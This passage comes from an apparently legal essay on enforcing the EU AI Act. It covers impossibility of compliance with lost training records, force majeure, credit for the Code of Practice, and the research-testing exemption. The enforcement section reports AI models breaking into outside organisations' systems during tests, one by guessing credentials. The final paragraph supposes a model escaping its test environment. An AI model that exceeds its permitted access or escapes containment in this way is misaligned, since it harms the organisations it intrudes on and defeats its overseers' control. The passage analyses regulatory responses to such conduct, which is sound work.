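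A Montessori school that competed with exempt institutions challenged this, and the Court annulled that part of the decision. It held that recovery is absolutely impossible only if the difficulties are real and no alternative method exists. The Commission had considered only the databases, and should also have examined whether Italy could recover at least part of the money in another way. In 2023 the Commission ordered Italy to recover the aid.

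The case concerned a member state, and the AI Act contains no such test, but a court would probably ask a provider the same two questions. Birch's provider, for example, has lost the web addresses of the pages it trained on, so it can't list the main domains in its public summary. It would have to show that the addresses are really gone. It would also have to try to identify the domains in other ways, such as checking old backups, getting records from the contractors who ran the crawler, or searching public web archives for samples of the stored text. If it could identify half of the domains, it would have to publish those.

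It also matters why the provider cannot comply. In *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft* (11/70, 1970), which concerned a deposit for exports of maize, the Court described *force majeure* as unusual circumstances outside a trader's control, whose consequences the trader could not have avoided without excessive sacrifice, despite all due care. A fire that destroyed both the crawl logs and the backups might qualify, but a setting that deleted the logs every 90 days would not, because the provider chose it. If the duty already applied when the logs disappeared, the Commission could fine the provider for failing to keep what it needed to comply.

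Providers of older models have additional protection. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court held that when the Commission publishes rules on how it will use its discretion, it can't depart from them in a particular case without good reason. By this logic, the Guidelines restrict the Commission, which would find it difficult to fine Alder's provider for failing to retrain Alder when paragraph 111 says that providers in this position don't have to.

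If a provider cannot meet a duty through no fault of its own, lawyers could still disagree about whether there is an infringement that nobody can be fined for or no infringement at all. The answer affects the five-year time limit, which would never begin if the missing list of domains were a continuing infringement. It makes more sense to treat any infringement as ending once the provider has published everything it can recover.

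The answer makes no difference under Article 93, which does not require fault. If Birch gives substantial help with making a biological weapon and no available safeguard is good enough, the Commission can request withdrawal even though the provider has been careful throughout. The principle of proportionality weighs against withdrawal when the gap is harmless. If Alder's provider can't explain why it set a quality filter at 0.4, withdrawing Alder would achieve no more than an honest note in the documentation.

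The Commission could also request a recall of Alder's weights, although the provider can't reach most of the copies. If the provider promptly did what it could, the remaining copies would be poor evidence of intent or negligence.

### Other ways to comply, and credit for the Code

A provider that has not followed the Code can show "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Articles 53(4) and 55(2). It must explain why those means are adequate, and the Commission assesses the explanation. This also applies to a company that signs only part of the Code. For example, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties in Article 53.

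The phrase lets a provider choose a different method, but not do less than the article requires. This helps most with Article 55(1)(b), where later safeguards can replace earlier ones. It hardly helps with the public summary, because Article 53(1)(d) prescribes the template.

Following the Code can reduce a fine. Under the Guidelines, the Commission "may" treat commitments a provider has implemented under the Code as a mitigating factor. Article 101 of the Act is more favourable to providers because it requires the Commission to take account of commitments "made" in codes of practice. The Act prevails over the Guidelines, so the Commission can't entirely ignore that a provider signed the Code, but it decides how much weight to give a commitment the provider didn't keep.

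The Commission also supervises signatories differently, concentrating on whether they follow the Code. A provider that comes under Article 55 after release can still sign, and can then measure its progress against the Code's detailed list of steps. But the AI Office can also use that list to see easily which steps the provider has missed.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the name "Simple request for information". EU competition law allows a company to decline to answer a request of that name. The AI Act does not, and Stan notes that the Commission can fine a provider merely for refusing.

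Mätzler infers from the requests that the Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose and pose systemic risk, written the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or complied in another way. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and reports from downstream companies, so it may learn about gaps in a provider's records from someone other than the provider.

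In October the Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The Office had first examined documents that the two companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising a Euronews report.

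On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to Stanciuc's account of 6 December, the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had broken into any EU-based organisations.

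Google may face similar questions. It said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that the model treated as permitted in the test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

These cases concern security and the control of models under test, so they may reveal little about how the Commission will treat lost records. There appears to be no public decision yet on a provider that says it can't comply.

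### Does the research exemption block an investigation?

All of these break-ins happened during tests, so the dispute over Article 2(8), which excludes most testing before release, affects any investigation. The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, has two other relevant exclusions. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which hardly fits a model that a company is testing and intends to sell. Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before release out of the definition of a general-purpose AI model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

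Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act offers some support for this, since it evidently regulates some activity before release. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks that stem from a model's "development", and Article 52(1) can require a provider to notify the Commission before release.

A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, so Article 55 has no provider to apply to if the model is never released. The Commission's case is much stronger if the model in the test counts as already on the market. A decision may therefore depend less on how serious a break-in was than on which model carried it out and when the company released it.

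Article 2(8) gives only limited help to a provider that starts late. It excludes activity before release from the Act, but it doesn't excuse the provider from describing that activity later. Annex XI requires information about training and testing, most of which takes place before release, so the documentation duty would require almost nothing if the exclusion covered it too. Suppose Birch escaped from a test environment in August 2025, two months before its release. The Commission could request the records of that test to assess Birch's current risks, but it could hardly fine the provider for the escape.
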